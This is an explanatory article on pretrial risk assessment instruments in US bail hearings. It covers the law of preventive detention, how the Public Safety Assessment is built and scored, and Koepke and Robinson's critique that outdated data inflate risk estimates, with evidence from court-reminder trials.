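# Risk assessment instruments in bail decisions and the Koepke and Robinson critique

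## What is decided at a bail hearing, and why did courts turn to risk scores?

A pretrial risk assessment instrument (or risk instrument) is a statistical tool that scores an arrested person's chance of missing court or being arrested again before the case ends. In many parts of the United States, a judge sees this score when deciding whether a person who has not been convicted of the charge will wait for trial at home or in jail. Most instruments add up points for things like age, past convictions and missed court dates, and the total puts the person in a risk category.

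More courts adopted the instruments in the 2010s, mainly to move away from money bail, which keeps people in jail if they cannot pay for their release. In 2018 John Logan Koepke and David G. Robinson, of the research group Upturn, criticized the instruments in a law review article, *Danger Ahead*. They argued that the scores overstate risk because they rest on data from bail systems that have since changed, and that expressing risk as a number hides moral choices.

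### From booking to the hearing

Suppose police arrest a 34-year-old man for felony theft. At the jail, officers book him by taking his fingerprints and photograph, entering the charge and looking up his record. In some counties he can then leave by paying the amount listed for his charge on a bail schedule. Otherwise he waits for a first appearance before a judge or magistrate. How long he waits depends on the state. Just under half of the states set the time limit in vague wording such as "without unnecessary delay", according to the National Conference of State Legislatures' *Pretrial Trends*.

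Nobody decides guilt at this hearing. The judge typically has the charge, the police account, the criminal record and, where the county uses an instrument, the score. A defence lawyer may or may not be there. Montgomery County, Pennsylvania, began providing one at every arraignment only with its 2022 reforms, as the Vera Institute of Justice's *New Report Shows Progress But Still Unaffordable Bail Practices in Montgomery County* (2026) notes. The judge then has roughly four options:

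- Release on recognizance. The man promises to return and pays nothing.
- Release under supervision. He goes home but must, for example, report to a pretrial officer or wear an electronic monitor.
- Money bail. With an unsecured bond he pays nothing now and owes the sum if he misses court. With a secured bond he stays in jail until someone pays. That can mean the full amount in cash, which the court returns at the end of the case, or a fee (often 10%) to a commercial bondsman, who guarantees the rest and keeps the fee.
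- Detention. He stays in jail whatever he could pay. Where the reason is what he might do if released, this is preventive detention.

State constitutions commonly contain a "right to bail". The National Conference of State Legislatures' *Framework of Pretrial Release* explains this as a right to leave jail before trial after agreeing to return to court, which is distinct from any payment. So a judge who sets bail at an amount the defendant cannot pay has formally granted release, even though the defendant stays in jail.

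### From flight to danger

For most of American history, a judge setting bail was officially supposed to consider only whether the defendant would return for trial. In *Stack v. Boyle* (1951), the Supreme Court said that bail is excessive, and so breaches the Eighth Amendment, if it exceeds what is reasonably needed to secure the defendant's presence. But in *Disentangling Flight Risk from Dangerousness* (2016), the law professor Lauryn Gouldin cites studies going back to 1927 which found that in practice judges also used bail to detain defendants they thought were dangerous.

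The bail reforms of the 1960s sought to reduce the use of money bail and did not address whether defendants were dangerous. In 1961, Vera Foundation staff in Manhattan began interviewing arrested people about their jobs, families and addresses. They recommended release on recognizance for those who scored enough points, an early form of today's risk scores. The Bail Reform Act of 1966 then required federal judges to release people in noncapital cases without money bail unless that would not reasonably assure their return to court.

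Judges deciding bail could openly consider danger to others in the District of Columbia from 1970, and in the federal courts from the Bail Reform Act of 1984. Congress passed the 1984 Act in response to what a Senate report called "the alarming problem of crimes committed by persons on release". Under the Act, a judge must order detention if no condition of release will reasonably assure both the person's appearance in court and the safety of others.

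The test case involved two unusual defendants, Anthony Salerno and Vincent Cafaro, whom federal prosecutors described as the boss and a captain of the Genovese crime family. To have them detained in 1986, the prosecutors relied on wiretaps and offered two witnesses who would tie Salerno to murder conspiracies. An appeals court held that the Constitution forbids jailing people simply to prevent future crimes. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling 6–3 in *United States v. Salerno* (1987).

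Chief Justice Rehnquist's majority opinion treated detention under the Act as regulation rather than punishment, because Congress wanted to prevent danger and had not gone beyond what that aim required. It then held that the government's interest in safety can outweigh an individual's liberty when the law is narrow enough. The majority found the Act narrow enough. It covered only serious charges and gave the accused a prompt hearing with a lawyer and the right to cross-examine. The government had to prove danger by clear and convincing evidence, the judge had to give written reasons, and the accused could appeal quickly. The Court also found nothing in the text of the Eighth Amendment that limits the government to considering the risk of flight. It said that liberty remained "the norm" and detention before trial the "carefully limited exception".

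Justice Marshall, dissenting, thought the regulation argument would justify far too much. If Congress found that unemployed people commit a large share of violent crime, and that much of it happens at night, the majority's logic would let it put every unemployed person under a dusk-to-dawn curfew and call that regulation. Marshall also pointed out that the government had by then agreed to release Cafaro, who had become an informant.

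In *Salerno*, the Court held only that the Act could operate lawfully in some cases. The two men had attacked it on its face, which meant showing that it never could. The evidence concerned what these two men had said on tape and allegedly plotted, and included no estimate of how often people with similar records commit crimes. Still, anyone who wants to build a score can cite the Court's statement, taken from its earlier decision on juvenile detention, that there is "nothing inherently unattainable about a prediction of future criminal conduct".

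Many states moved the same way. New Jersey voters amended their constitution in 2014 to let judges detain people on public safety grounds, alongside a law that moved the state away from money bail. The trend has continued. *Detention by Design* (2026), by The Bail Project, a charity that posts bail for people and campaigns against cash bail, warns that states are gradually weakening the right to release. It examines constitutional amendments that states proposed or passed between 2021 and 2025 and, according to Davis Vanguard's *Report Finds Growing Trend of Limiting Pretrial Protections in States* (2026), finds more people eligible for detention with fewer guaranteed protections.

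A judge today usually has to assess two risks, flight and danger, and Gouldin argues that judges, statutes and most of the instruments then in use failed to separate them. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A reminder may get a forgetful person to court, but it doesn't prevent violence. Failure to appear also covers more than flight, since it means any missed court date, whatever the reason. In the federal figures for 2009, 17% of released felony defendants missed at least one date, but only 3% were still missing at the end of the one-year study.

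### The case against money bail

Koepke and Robinson cite figures showing that about 38% of felony defendants in the 75 most populous counties stayed in jail until their cases ended, about 90% of them because they could not pay bail. Both figures come from *Felony Defendants in Large Urban Counties, 2009*, by the federal statistician Brian Reaves (2013), which followed a sample of felony cases filed in those counties in May 2009. The data were nine years old when Koepke and Robinson used them and are seventeen years old now. They also leave out misdemeanours and smaller counties.

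The 38% includes 34% who had a bail amount and did not post it, and 4% whom judges refused bail. The median bail was $25,000 among people who stayed in jail and $6,000 among those who got out. For theft, the charge in the example above, the medians were $15,000 and $3,500. If the man's bail were $15,000, a 10% fee would be $1,500, which is nonrefundable.

Not all of the 34% were people whom judges meant to release. Detained murder defendants had a median bail of $1 million, and a judge who sets that figure presumably does not expect anyone to pay it. Gouldin calls this pretextual preventive detention: the judge uses a high bail to jail a person for dangerousness, without the hearing and proof that *Salerno* relied on. Critics thus objected that money bail kept harmless people in jail because they were poor and let judges detain people they feared without saying so. It also let dangerous people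 buy their release, which won over some reformers who cared more about crime than about jail numbers.

A federal survey of 1988 cases, archived by the Office of Justice Programs, found the same pattern. In that survey, 34% of felony defendants were detained until their case ended, and 89% of those detained had bail set but hadn't paid it. But the share of releases that carried financial conditions rose from 37% in 1990 to 61% in 2009, and Reaves attributes nearly all of the rise to commercial bonds.

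There is no newer national equivalent. The government halted the series in 2009 over its cost and doubts about how representative it was, according to the Office of Justice Programs (2019). The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Pretrial Release* page lists the successor as still under development. The Bureau does count the people in jail on a given day, and it reports that at midyear 2024 some 450,700 of them, or 68%, had not been convicted on their current charge. This share is not comparable to Reaves's 38%, because a one-day count is far more likely to include people who stay for months than people who leave after a night. The number of unconvicted people in jail has barely changed since 2014, when it was 457,500, although yearly jail admissions fell from 11.5 million to 7.9 million over the same decade, according to the Bureau's *Jail Inmates in 2024*.

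Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, dropped its cash bail schedule for misdemeanours in 2019 because of a lawsuit. The share of people arrested for misdemeanours who had to post cash fell from 85% in 2015 to 14% in 2024, and the share jailed before trial fell from 60% to 10%, according to a Duke Law School report cited by the Pretrial Justice Institute (2025). In Montgomery County, the Vera Institute studied nearly 1,000 hearings in 2024 and 2025 and found real progress after reforms, but courts still set bail that people could not afford.

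People jailed before trial can lose their jobs and homes, and some plead guilty because a plea is the quickest way out. In Reaves's data, courts convicted 77% of detained defendants and 59% of released ones. Detention cannot explain the whole gap, because judges tend to detain people with longer records and stronger cases against them. But research designed to separate the effect of detention from these differences points in the same direction. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Research in 2025 Covers Broad Array of System Practices* cites new work which found that pretrial detention contributes to later arrests. If so, jailing a person to protect the public prevents some crime now but contributes to some later.

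### The turn to scores

A court that gives up money bail still has to decide whom to release, and on what terms. Reformers did not much trust judges to do this unaided. Glen Dalakian's *Open the Jail Cell Doors, HAL* (2018) opens with a New York judge who said in a 2017 hearing that one can stare at a defendant and sense that the person "is just going to take a hike". It also cites research in which Connecticut judges set bail 25% higher for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Judges also have an incentive to detain, because a judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may end up in the newspapers, while nobody hears about the detained person who would have come back to court and caused no trouble. Risk scores offered consistency, and a judge could point to a low score if a release went badly. Dalakian endorses the instruments cautiously, since without safeguards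 they could reinforce the disparities they were supposed to reduce.

Risk instruments spread quickly. Koepke and Robinson count at least twenty laws in fourteen states from 2012 onwards that brought them into bail decisions or encouraged their use. Gouldin, citing the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, reports that around 10% of US jurisdictions had one by 2015. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers estimates in *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments* that by about 2018 a quarter of the population lived somewhere that used one. These two figures don't give a growth rate, because the first counts jurisdictions and the second counts people. The Arnold foundation also paid for the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which became one of the most widely used instruments. New Jersey applied it statewide from 2017. The US Department of Justice gave grants for work with such tools,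 and bail reform in general had support in both parties.

Defence lawyers also supported risk scores, which is perhaps more surprising. On 10 May 2017, in the National Association for Public Defense (NAPD)'s *Joint Statement in Support of the Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, five organisations of public defenders and criminal defence lawyers "strongly" endorsed validated risk instruments for every jurisdiction. They knew the objection that the scores would carry existing racial bias forward. They answered that this risk called for close monitoring, but that the existing system treated Black and Hispanic people too badly to justify doing without the instruments.

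The evidence offered for risk scores was thin. Washington, DC, released 90% of arrested people without a financial bond, but it also did not allow anyone to be jailed because they couldn't pay, so its release rate cannot show what a score adds. An example from Multnomah County, Oregon, concerned juveniles. Figures from Colorado compared people who received pretrial services with people who did not, so at most they measured the effect of the services. New Jersey's reform was only months old.

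The conditions that the groups attached to their endorsement have held up better. They wanted defence lawyers to help choose the instrument, regular publication of release rates by race, and a contested hearing at which a lawyer could tell the judge what was left out of the score. For preventive detention, they asked for a separate hearing, clear and convincing evidence, and a fast appeal. These were much the same protections that the Supreme Court had relied on in *Salerno*. Two years later, the same groups replaced the endorsement with a more reserved *Joint Statement Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019).

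### Four ways to measure a score

Arguments about whether the instruments work often depend on which number a writer picks. Suppose, for example, that a court releases 100 people, and an instrument labels 20 of them high risk and 80 low risk. Police later rearrest 8 people from each group.

| | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Labelled low risk | 8 | 72 | 80 |
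| All released | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the whole group that has the outcome, here 16 of 100, or 16%. That is also the rearrest rate Reaves found among released felony defendants in 2009. Rearrest is an imperfect measure of new crime because it misses crimes that police never solve and includes arrests of innocent people.

With a base rate this low, a high-risk label can be informative and still be wrong about most of the people who get it. In the example, 40% of the high-risk group are rearrested, which is four times the rate in the low-risk group, but 12 of the 20 people in the high-risk group are not rearrested.

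The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom the instrument had labelled high risk. Here it is 12 of 84, or 14%. The same 12 people make up 60% of everyone labelled high risk, so a critic and a defender of the instrument can each quote a correct figure and seem to disagree about the facts.

The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a score ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not, with a tie counting as half. The example has 16 × 84 = 1,344 such pairs. The rearrested person has the higher label in 8 × 72 = 576 of them, and the two people have the same label in another 672, which adds 336. The AUC is therefore 912/1,344, or about 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

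An instrument is calibrated if the failure rates its scores imply match the rates that later occur. The instrument in the example is perfectly calibrated if its manual gives rearrest rates of 40% for high-risk people and 10% for low-risk people. Suppose instead that the manual gives 60% for the high-risk group, perhaps because its data come from a time when more people failed. Everyone keeps the same label and the AUC is still 0.68, but a judge who trusts the manual will think a high-risk defendant has a 60% chance of rearrest when the actual chance is 40%.

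## How are the instruments built, and what does the judge receive?

The points for each item and the failure rates in an instrument's manual come from data on people whom courts released years earlier. The finished instrument usually fits on a page or two.

### From past cases to points

Developers first need a large set of closed cases. For the PSA, they wanted data that covered several jurisdictions and had already been used to build or test a risk instrument. Utah Courts' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* lists nine datasets that qualified: seven from states (Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Kentucky, Maine, Ohio and Virginia), one from the federal courts and one from the District of Columbia.

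Together they held 1,515,051 cases, and the researchers kept the 746,525 in which the defendant was released at some point before the case ended. People who stayed in jail had no chance to skip court or commit a crime outside, so no one could observe what they would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for the people who got out, and those people probably differ from the ones who did not.

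The developers then choose what to predict. For the PSA they chose failure to appear, any rearrest, and rearrest for a violent offence. Earlier instruments built on data from several jurisdictions combined failure to appear and rearrest in one score.

Next comes the search for predictors. The PSA datasets contained 960 candidates, including drug use, housing, employment and family situation. The researchers compared failure rates with and without each factor and then tested the factors together, because many of them overlap. A person with a pending charge, for example, is also more likely to have past convictions. The usual method for separating overlapping factors is logistic regression, which fits an equation of this form:

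ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance of failure. Each x is 1 if the person has a given factor and 0 if not, and each b measures how much that factor adds when the others stay the same. Raising e to the power b gives the odds ratio. Suppose police rearrest 30 of 100 people with a pending charge and 15 of 100 otherwise similar people without one. The odds are 30/70 and 15/85, so the odds ratio is about 2.4.

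Christopher Lowenkamp, who developed the PSA with Marie VanNostrand, told researchers at Stanford Law School (2019) that the two had based the points on odds ratios and rounded them to make scoring easier. An odds ratio of 2.4 would become 2 points. This is a shortcut, since odds ratios multiply in the regression while points are added on the score sheet. A point total is therefore not a probability, and to find the failure rate for a total, someone has to go back to the old cases and count how many people with that total failed.

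The last step is to group the point totals into categories. Lovins and Magnuson (2026) explain in *Evidence to Move Forward* that the PSA's developers merged totals where they saw no discernible difference in outcomes. For instance, people with 3 or 4 points for failure to appear get the same score.

A developer runs a regression once, and courts may use the resulting points for a decade, which was still the normal arrangement in 2026. This is not machine learning in the current sense, where software keeps adjusting a model with thousands or billions of parameters. A researcher interviewed by Policy Research Associates (2024) said a typical pretrial instrument has 7 to 14 items. Lovins and Magnuson, who tested the PSA in Multnomah County, Oregon, list the same points in January 2026 that the PSA's publishers listed in 2020. For *Triage Score* (2026), Imai, Shin and colleagues used a language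 model to process police statements in their study of judges' decisions in Utah, but the judges received the PSA's ordinary whole-number scores.

### Scoring one defendant

The PSA's nine inputs are age and eight items about the current case and criminal history. The points below come from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A dash means the item does not count towards that outcome.

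| Input | Failure to appear | Rearrest | Violent rearrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2, plus 1 if aged 20 or younger |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Past misdemeanour conviction | 1 for any past conviction | 1 | 1 for any past conviction |
| Past felony conviction | (same point) | 1 | (same point) |
| Past violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
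| Missed court in the past two years | 2 for once, 4 for more | 1 for once, 2 for more | – |
| Missed court more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Past sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The first two totals become scores from 1 to 6. Stanford Law School lists the share of people in the development data who failed at each score:

| Score | Failure to appear: points | Missed court | Rearrest: points | Rearrested |
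|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 15% | 1–2 | 15% |
| 3 | 2 | 20% | 3–4 | 23% |
| 4 | 3–4 | 31% | 5–6 | 30% |
| 5 | 5–6 | 35% | 7–8 | 48% |
| 6 | 7 | 40% | 9–13 | 55% |

Suppose the 34-year-old arrested for felony theft was convicted of a misdemeanour last year and served 60 days in jail. He missed one court date in that case fourteen months ago, and he has no other charge pending.

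For failure to appear, he gets 1 point for the conviction and 2 for the missed court date, and these 3 points convert to a score of 4. For rearrest, he gets 1 point for the misdemeanour, 1 for the missed court date and 2 for the jail sentence, and these 4 points convert to a score of 3. For violence, he gets only 1 point, for having a conviction.

If he had made it to court that day, he would have 1 failure-to-appear point instead of 3, and his score would be 2 instead of 4. In the development data, 31% of people with a score of 4 missed court, compared with 15% of people with a score of 2. His rearrest score would not change, because 3 points and 4 points fall in the same category. If he had missed the date three years ago instead, he would have 2 failure-to-appear points and a score of 3.

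A pending charge would affect his rearrest score more. It adds 3 points, more than any other item, which is enough to raise his score from 3 to 5. In the development data, 48% of people with a score of 5 were rearrested. The charge is only an accusation, and a court may later dismiss it.

The theft charge adds nothing to his two scores, which would be the same if police had arrested him for robbery. A robbery charge would add 2 points toward the violence flag, leaving him short of the 4 it requires. The seriousness of the charge may still matter a great deal to the judge, who has to consider it separately from the two scores.

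Even among people with a failure-to-appear score of 6, 60% did not miss court. The observed rearrest rate rises unevenly with the rearrest score, by 5 percentage points from 1 to 2 and by 18 from 4 to 5.

The violence flag needs the most care. Its points also convert to a scale from 1 to 6, and anyone at 4 or above gets the flag. In the development data, 4.3% of people at level 4 were rearrested for a violent offence, 6.1% at level 5 and 11.1% at level 6. A judge who sees only "yes" beside "violence" could easily assume a much higher risk.

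### What reaches the judge

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (2022) prohibits courts that use the PSA from scoring it by hand, to avoid mistakes, and requires them to use software. Staff must report the two scores and the flag separately and show the result for each of the nine inputs, so a defence lawyer can check them. If the records wrongly show a missed court date, for example, the lawyer can see how the error affected the score.

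Staff must also interpret some of the inputs. For example, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Scoring Manual 2022 Edition* clarifies that they should judge whether a charge was pending as of the time of arrest.

In the trial that Imai and colleagues ran in Utah, judges received a full PSA report with the scores, the nine inputs, the events in the person's record that produced those inputs, and a recommendation from a locally written grid. They made their first decision from a file, without a hearing, so neither the defendant nor a lawyer could speak. Besides the report, they had the charges, a sworn statement of a paragraph or two (almost always by the arresting officer), and whatever criminal history they looked up online.

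The Utah software could not score a person who had a record from another state that it could not read. Judges elsewhere often have more information. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research says that a judge may consider factors besides the PSA, including the strength of the evidence, family ties, work history and arguments from both sides, and that the judge always makes the final decision.

Courts also choose how to present the numbers. A sample display from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, posted by Fresno County, California, lists success rates of 89% for a failure-to-appear score of 1 and 85% for a rearrest score of 2. The 85% is the share not rearrested, which matches the 15% rearrest rate in the table above.

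Multnomah County leaves the violence flag off the report. According to Lovins and Magnuson, places that use the PSA have consistently found the flag unreliable, and it labels too many people as likely to be violent. County staff still record it, using a local list of violent offences, so that researchers can test it. Judges there use the other two scores to decide how closely to monitor someone after release, not whether to release them.

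### Where the data came from

The PSA's sample is far larger than those behind the other well-known instruments.

| Instrument | Development sample | Date of the cases |
|---|---|---|
| PSA | 746,525 released defendants from about 300 jurisdictions | 2001–2011 |
| Virginia | 1,971 cases | 1998–1999 |
| Ohio | Over 1,800 cases for the whole family of instruments | 2006–2007 |
| Florida | 1,757 cases | 2011 |
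| COMPAS | Inmates, probationers and parolees; a separate sample for the pretrial scale | 2004–2005 for the general sample |

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) describes the PSA as built from 1.5 million cases, but that is the number collected, about twice the number used. The "approximately 300 jurisdictions" include federal court districts: Utah Courts' list has 189 counties and cities plus the 94 federal districts, 283 in total. The large sample makes the estimates more precise but does not make them representative, because the data came from places that already kept records good enough for research, and only seven states supplied state-court data.

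Ohio's total of 1,800 covers instruments for several stages of a criminal case. *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* (Petis, 2023) reports that the first test of the pretrial instrument used only 452 cases and did not look at failure to appear. Yet a comparison by the R Street Institute (2023), a think tank, lists failure to appear as one of the outcomes the instrument is meant to predict. Petis reports that later studies covered both outcomes and found that the instrument predicted them fairly well.

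COMPAS is a commercial family of scales, best known for a dispute over racial bias. Its general scales use the 2004 to 2005 sample as a comparison group, so that the software can rank a person against others. According to the company's guide, reproduced in the Ohio Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Pretrial and Risk Assessment Tool List* (2017), the pretrial scale came instead from a study of felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan, published in 2010. Those defendants are a more suitable group for predicting what happens before trial, but they all came from one county.

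Developers have revised several of these instruments since. Virginia updated its 2003 instrument after a 2009 validation study found that some items did not predict failure, and revised it in 2016 after another study found no significant difference between some of its risk categories. Colorado revised the CPAT in 2020. The COMPAS pretrial scale now has a second version with eight items. The PSA has changed least. Its 2022 manual clarified how to score the inputs and kept to the original research. In *Danger Ahead*, Koepke and Robinson raised the question of whether old samples make today's forecasts too high.

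The instruments also differ in whether they require an interview with the defendant. The original CPAT had twelve items worth up to 82 points, and staff filled in eight of them from a face-to-face interview, according to the Pretrial Justice Institute's *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool* (2013). One was whether the defendant had a home or mobile phone. The Ohio instrument includes employment, stable housing and recent drug use. Washington, DC, uses 43 factors, including drug test results, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Tools*.

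The PSA's developers found that adding interview items did not improve its predictions. Leaving them out also saves staff time. Multnomah County switched to the PSA in June 2023 because its previous instrument, a modified version of Virginia's, required three interview questions, and staff could not complete enough interviews for the judges. In Virginia, a state Senate subcommittee backed a bill in February 2026 that would make interviews optional and recognise the PSA, according to Citizen Portal's *Senate committee backs bill recognizing the Public Safety Assessment for pretrial review* (2026), a machine-written summary of the meeting.

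The drawback is that a score based on records reflects almost nothing about a person's life now. If the man in the example found a steady job and moved in with his sister, his PSA scores would not change. But a score that goes up because someone has no phone or job penalizes people for being poor, which was one of reformers' objections to money bail.

### What the outcomes leave out

The law on preventive detention concerns flight and danger, but the instruments predict missed court dates and arrests, because those are what courts and police record.

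Under the PSA, a person has failed to appear if they missed a hearing and the court responded with a warrant or a similar action, whether they fled or forgot. If one judge issues a warrant at once and another gives people a day to turn up, the same behaviour will produce different failure rates.

Rearrest is broader still, because the PSA's definition includes an arrest by citation or summons, where police give the person a notice to come to court and may never take them to jail. A rearrest for shoplifting counts the same as one for attempted murder. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's summary nonetheless describes the goal of community safety as minimising "the likelihood of a person's rearrest". The violence flag comes closer to what the law means by danger, but violent rearrests are so rare that very few of the people it flags are rearrested for violence.

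Instruments that combine outcomes widen the gap. According to the R Street Institute, the outcomes that Virginia's instrument predicts include technical violations, which are breaches of release conditions such as failing to report to a pretrial officer. A high score from such an instrument could mean that a person is likely to be arrested, to miss court or to miss an appointment.

Using missed court dates and rearrests as outcomes is reasonable, because a developer who insisted on measuring flight and danger directly would probably have no data. Court records don't state why someone failed to appear, and most undetected crime leaves no record. Convictions can take months or years, and many cases end in plea bargains that don't reflect what happened. This defence supports using the scores with care, but a 23% rearrest rate still doesn't mean a 23% chance of hurting someone.

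Imai and colleagues raise a different problem, which better outcome data would not fix. Under the federal Bail Reform Act, a judge has to ask whether any condition of release would be enough. A risk score measures how often similar people failed, not what a given condition would have changed. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four groups by the effect cash bail would have: those who would stay out of trouble with or without it, those who would be rearrested either way, those whose rearrest it would prevent, and those whose rearrest it would cause. Two people with the same score could belong to different groups.

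The old data also do not quite show how people behave when released without conditions. The Kent County sample behind the COMPAS pretrial scale, for example, included both people released under supervision and people released without it. If supervision helped some of them, the observed failure rate is lower than it would have been without supervision.

### Open and proprietary instruments

The PSA is free for courts to use, and its inputs and points are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation for the man in the example. The owner of COMPAS, equivant (formerly Northpointe), names the eight items in its current pretrial scale: a felony as the top charge, a pending case, past failure to appear, a past arrest while on bail, a past jail sentence, drug history, employment and length of residence. Several of these resemble items in the PSA. But the company's guide does not give the points for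 each item, so a defence lawyer can't work out how much a client's unemployment added to the score.

The same guide gives a formula for a different COMPAS scale, for violent reoffending. The formula multiplies each of five inputs, such as age and history of violence, by a weight, but the guide prints every weight as "w" instead of giving its value. In the guide's example, an invented 51-year-old man with several past arrests for violence, first arrested at 33, falls in the third of ten risk bands. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would be in the eighth. The example shows that age matters greatly, but readers cannot calculate anyone's score without the weights.

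Publishing the points lets outsiders check the arithmetic and test the instrument on their own cases, but it doesn't show whether the developers chose the right outcomes or whether a court has recorded the inputs correctly. The scoring for the PSA's violence flag is fully public, but Multnomah County decided that its judges were better off not seeing the flag.

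## Why did Koepke and Robinson say the scores rest on outdated data?

Koepke and Robinson published *Danger Ahead* in the *Washington Law Review* in 2018. Both worked at Upturn, a nonprofit in Washington, DC, that Robinson had co-founded to study how technology affects civil rights. They said that legislators in all fifty states had changed their pretrial systems in the previous five years, and that many places had made risk instruments central to reform.

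Koepke and Robinson argued that risk assessment instruments can make what they called zombie predictions. If developers build an instrument on data from an older bail system, its forecasts don't account for any reduction in risk from later reforms, so they may be systematically too high. Earlier critics had mostly worried that the instruments would reinforce racial disparities or that defendants could not inspect the formulas, but this objection would apply even to an instrument with a public formula and no racial bias. They also warned that scores could make preventive detention look more scientific than it is.

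Upturn has both studied the issue and campaigned on it. It filed a brief asking the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania not to order a risk instrument for Philadelphia, and it told California's Judicial Council that the state's proposed rules on the instruments needed significant changes to be constitutionally defensible. It also co-led a MacArthur Foundation project on pretrial risk, which has paid for work by researchers who favour the instruments.

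### How an old forecast could do harm

The argument is a chain of claims:

1. Developers count how often released people missed court or had a new arrest under the old system, when a county perhaps sent no reminders and released people mainly if they could pay.
2. The county then changes its practice. For example, it starts to text people before each hearing, and more of them come.
3. The instrument stays the same. A person with one recent missed date and one conviction gets the same points whether or not the county sends texts.
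4. The failure rate attached to those points is now too high.
5. A judge who relies on that rate orders closer supervision than the person needs, or detention.
6. The stricter treatment can itself cause failures. Someone with weekly appointments has more of them to miss, and someone who loses a job in jail may be more likely to commit a crime later.

The PSA's data, from 2001 to 2011, are old, but the claims about how reforms and stricter treatment affect people's behaviour need evidence.

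Every statistical forecast relies on past data, so the objection only works if something has changed since the data were collected that makes failure less likely. A judge's intuitions also come from past cases, but a judge can take into account that the county began texting people court reminders last spring, which a fixed score cannot do.

Some of the benefit of a reform slowly reaches the scores. Missed court dates add points to the PSA's failure-to-appear total, so defendants in a county that prevents them will later have fewer points. But this does not correct the failure rate attached to each total.

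### How much do reminders help?

The best evidence that a reform can lower risk comes from court reminders. In 2004 the jail in Jefferson County, Colorado, was nearly full, and about a quarter of the people in it were there for missing court, mostly in minor cases. The county paid for a ten-week experiment in which a caller phoned randomly chosen people with traffic or misdemeanour cases and no lawyer a week before their first hearing. The caller read a script with the court date, directions and a warning about the consequences of not coming.

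Normally 79% of such people came to court. Among those the caller reached, 88% came, a 43% drop in missed dates. Attendance was about 92% for people who took the call themselves and 87% when the caller left a message.

The caller also phoned some people the day after they had missed court. Judges had agreed to delay arrest warrants for five business days, and half of the people who got the message came in within that time, compared with 10% without a call. Someone who has fled is unlikely to return because of a phone call, so the result suggests that many of these people had forgotten or were confused or afraid.

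The county made the calls permanent. In 2007, 91% of the people the program reached came to court, compared with 71% of those it didn't reach. This 20-point gap is probably much larger than the effect of the calls, because people with a working phone number are likely to have more settled lives and to come to court more often anyway. In the original trial, the caller reached only 59% of the people on the list. If the other 41% had come at the 2007 rate of 71%, attendance for the whole list would have been about 81%, only 2 points above normal. This calculation is very rough and mixes figures from different years, but it shows how much the apparent effect of the calls can depend on who answers the phone.

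A better test compares everyone assigned to get a reminder with everyone assigned not to. New York City ran such a test with about 20,000 people who had received summonses for low-level offences and had given a mobile number. *Using Behavioral Science to Improve Criminal Justice Outcomes* (Cooke, Diop and colleagues, 2018) reports that text messages sent seven, three and one days before the hearing reduced missed dates by 21% on average. The most effective set of messages, which combined a warning about arrest with prompts to plan the journey, reduced the share of dates missed from 38% to 28%, a 26% reduction.

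The city had also redesigned the summons form, moving the date and place of the hearing to the top. Officers switched to the new form at different times in 2016, so the researchers could compare people who got a summons just before and just after their officer switched. Those with the new form missed court 13% less often. The texts reduced missed court dates further.

In interviews, some people told the researchers they had not known a missed date would lead to a warrant. Others knew but could not face losing a day's work. The hearing was typically 60 to 90 days after the ticket, long enough to forget it. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) published the work in *Science* as *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* and concluded that a meaningful share of people who fail to appear are not skipping court on purpose.

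Someone with a ticket for drinking in public may not behave like someone facing a felony charge. A newer trial, *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (2023), studied people more like those whom risk instruments score. It randomly assigned 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, to get text reminders or not. The clients faced felony charges, misdemeanour charges or alleged supervision violations. Courts issued warrants for missed dates against 12.1% of the clients without reminders and 9.7% of those with them, a reduction of about 20%. These clients already had a lawyer who could remind them, so the texts might help more where defendants have less support.

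Zottola, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Evidence*, summarise a 2022 meta-analysis of 12 studies of court reminders, covering 79,255 people. People who got a reminder were about 35% less likely to miss court. The effect was slightly weaker for people charged with felonies, perhaps because courts often already supervise them more closely. Zottola and colleagues caution that a reminder won't bring in someone who means to stay away, or who lacks transport or childcare. A review for Dane County, Wisconsin, which collected studies from several other counties, found that people mostly miss court because of practical and personal barriers like these, including unstable housing.

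So reminders do reduce missed dates, probably by somewhere between a fifth and a third. None of these studies shows that reminders reduce crime.

### What this would do to a PSA score

Among people with the highest failure-to-appear score in the PSA's development data, 40% missed court. If reminders cut missed dates by 26%, that rate would fall to 29.6% (40 × 0.74), which is below the 31% that the developers recorded for people with a score of 4. The table shows the same calculation for every score, using both the 26% reduction and the 20% reduction from Santa Clara.

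| Failure-to-appear score | Missed court in the development data | With 26% fewer missed dates | With 20% fewer missed dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7.4% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 15% | 11.1% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 20% | 14.8% | 16.0% |
| 4 | 31% | 22.9% | 24.8% |
| 5 | 35% | 25.9% | 28.0% |
| 6 | 40% | 29.6% | 32.0% |

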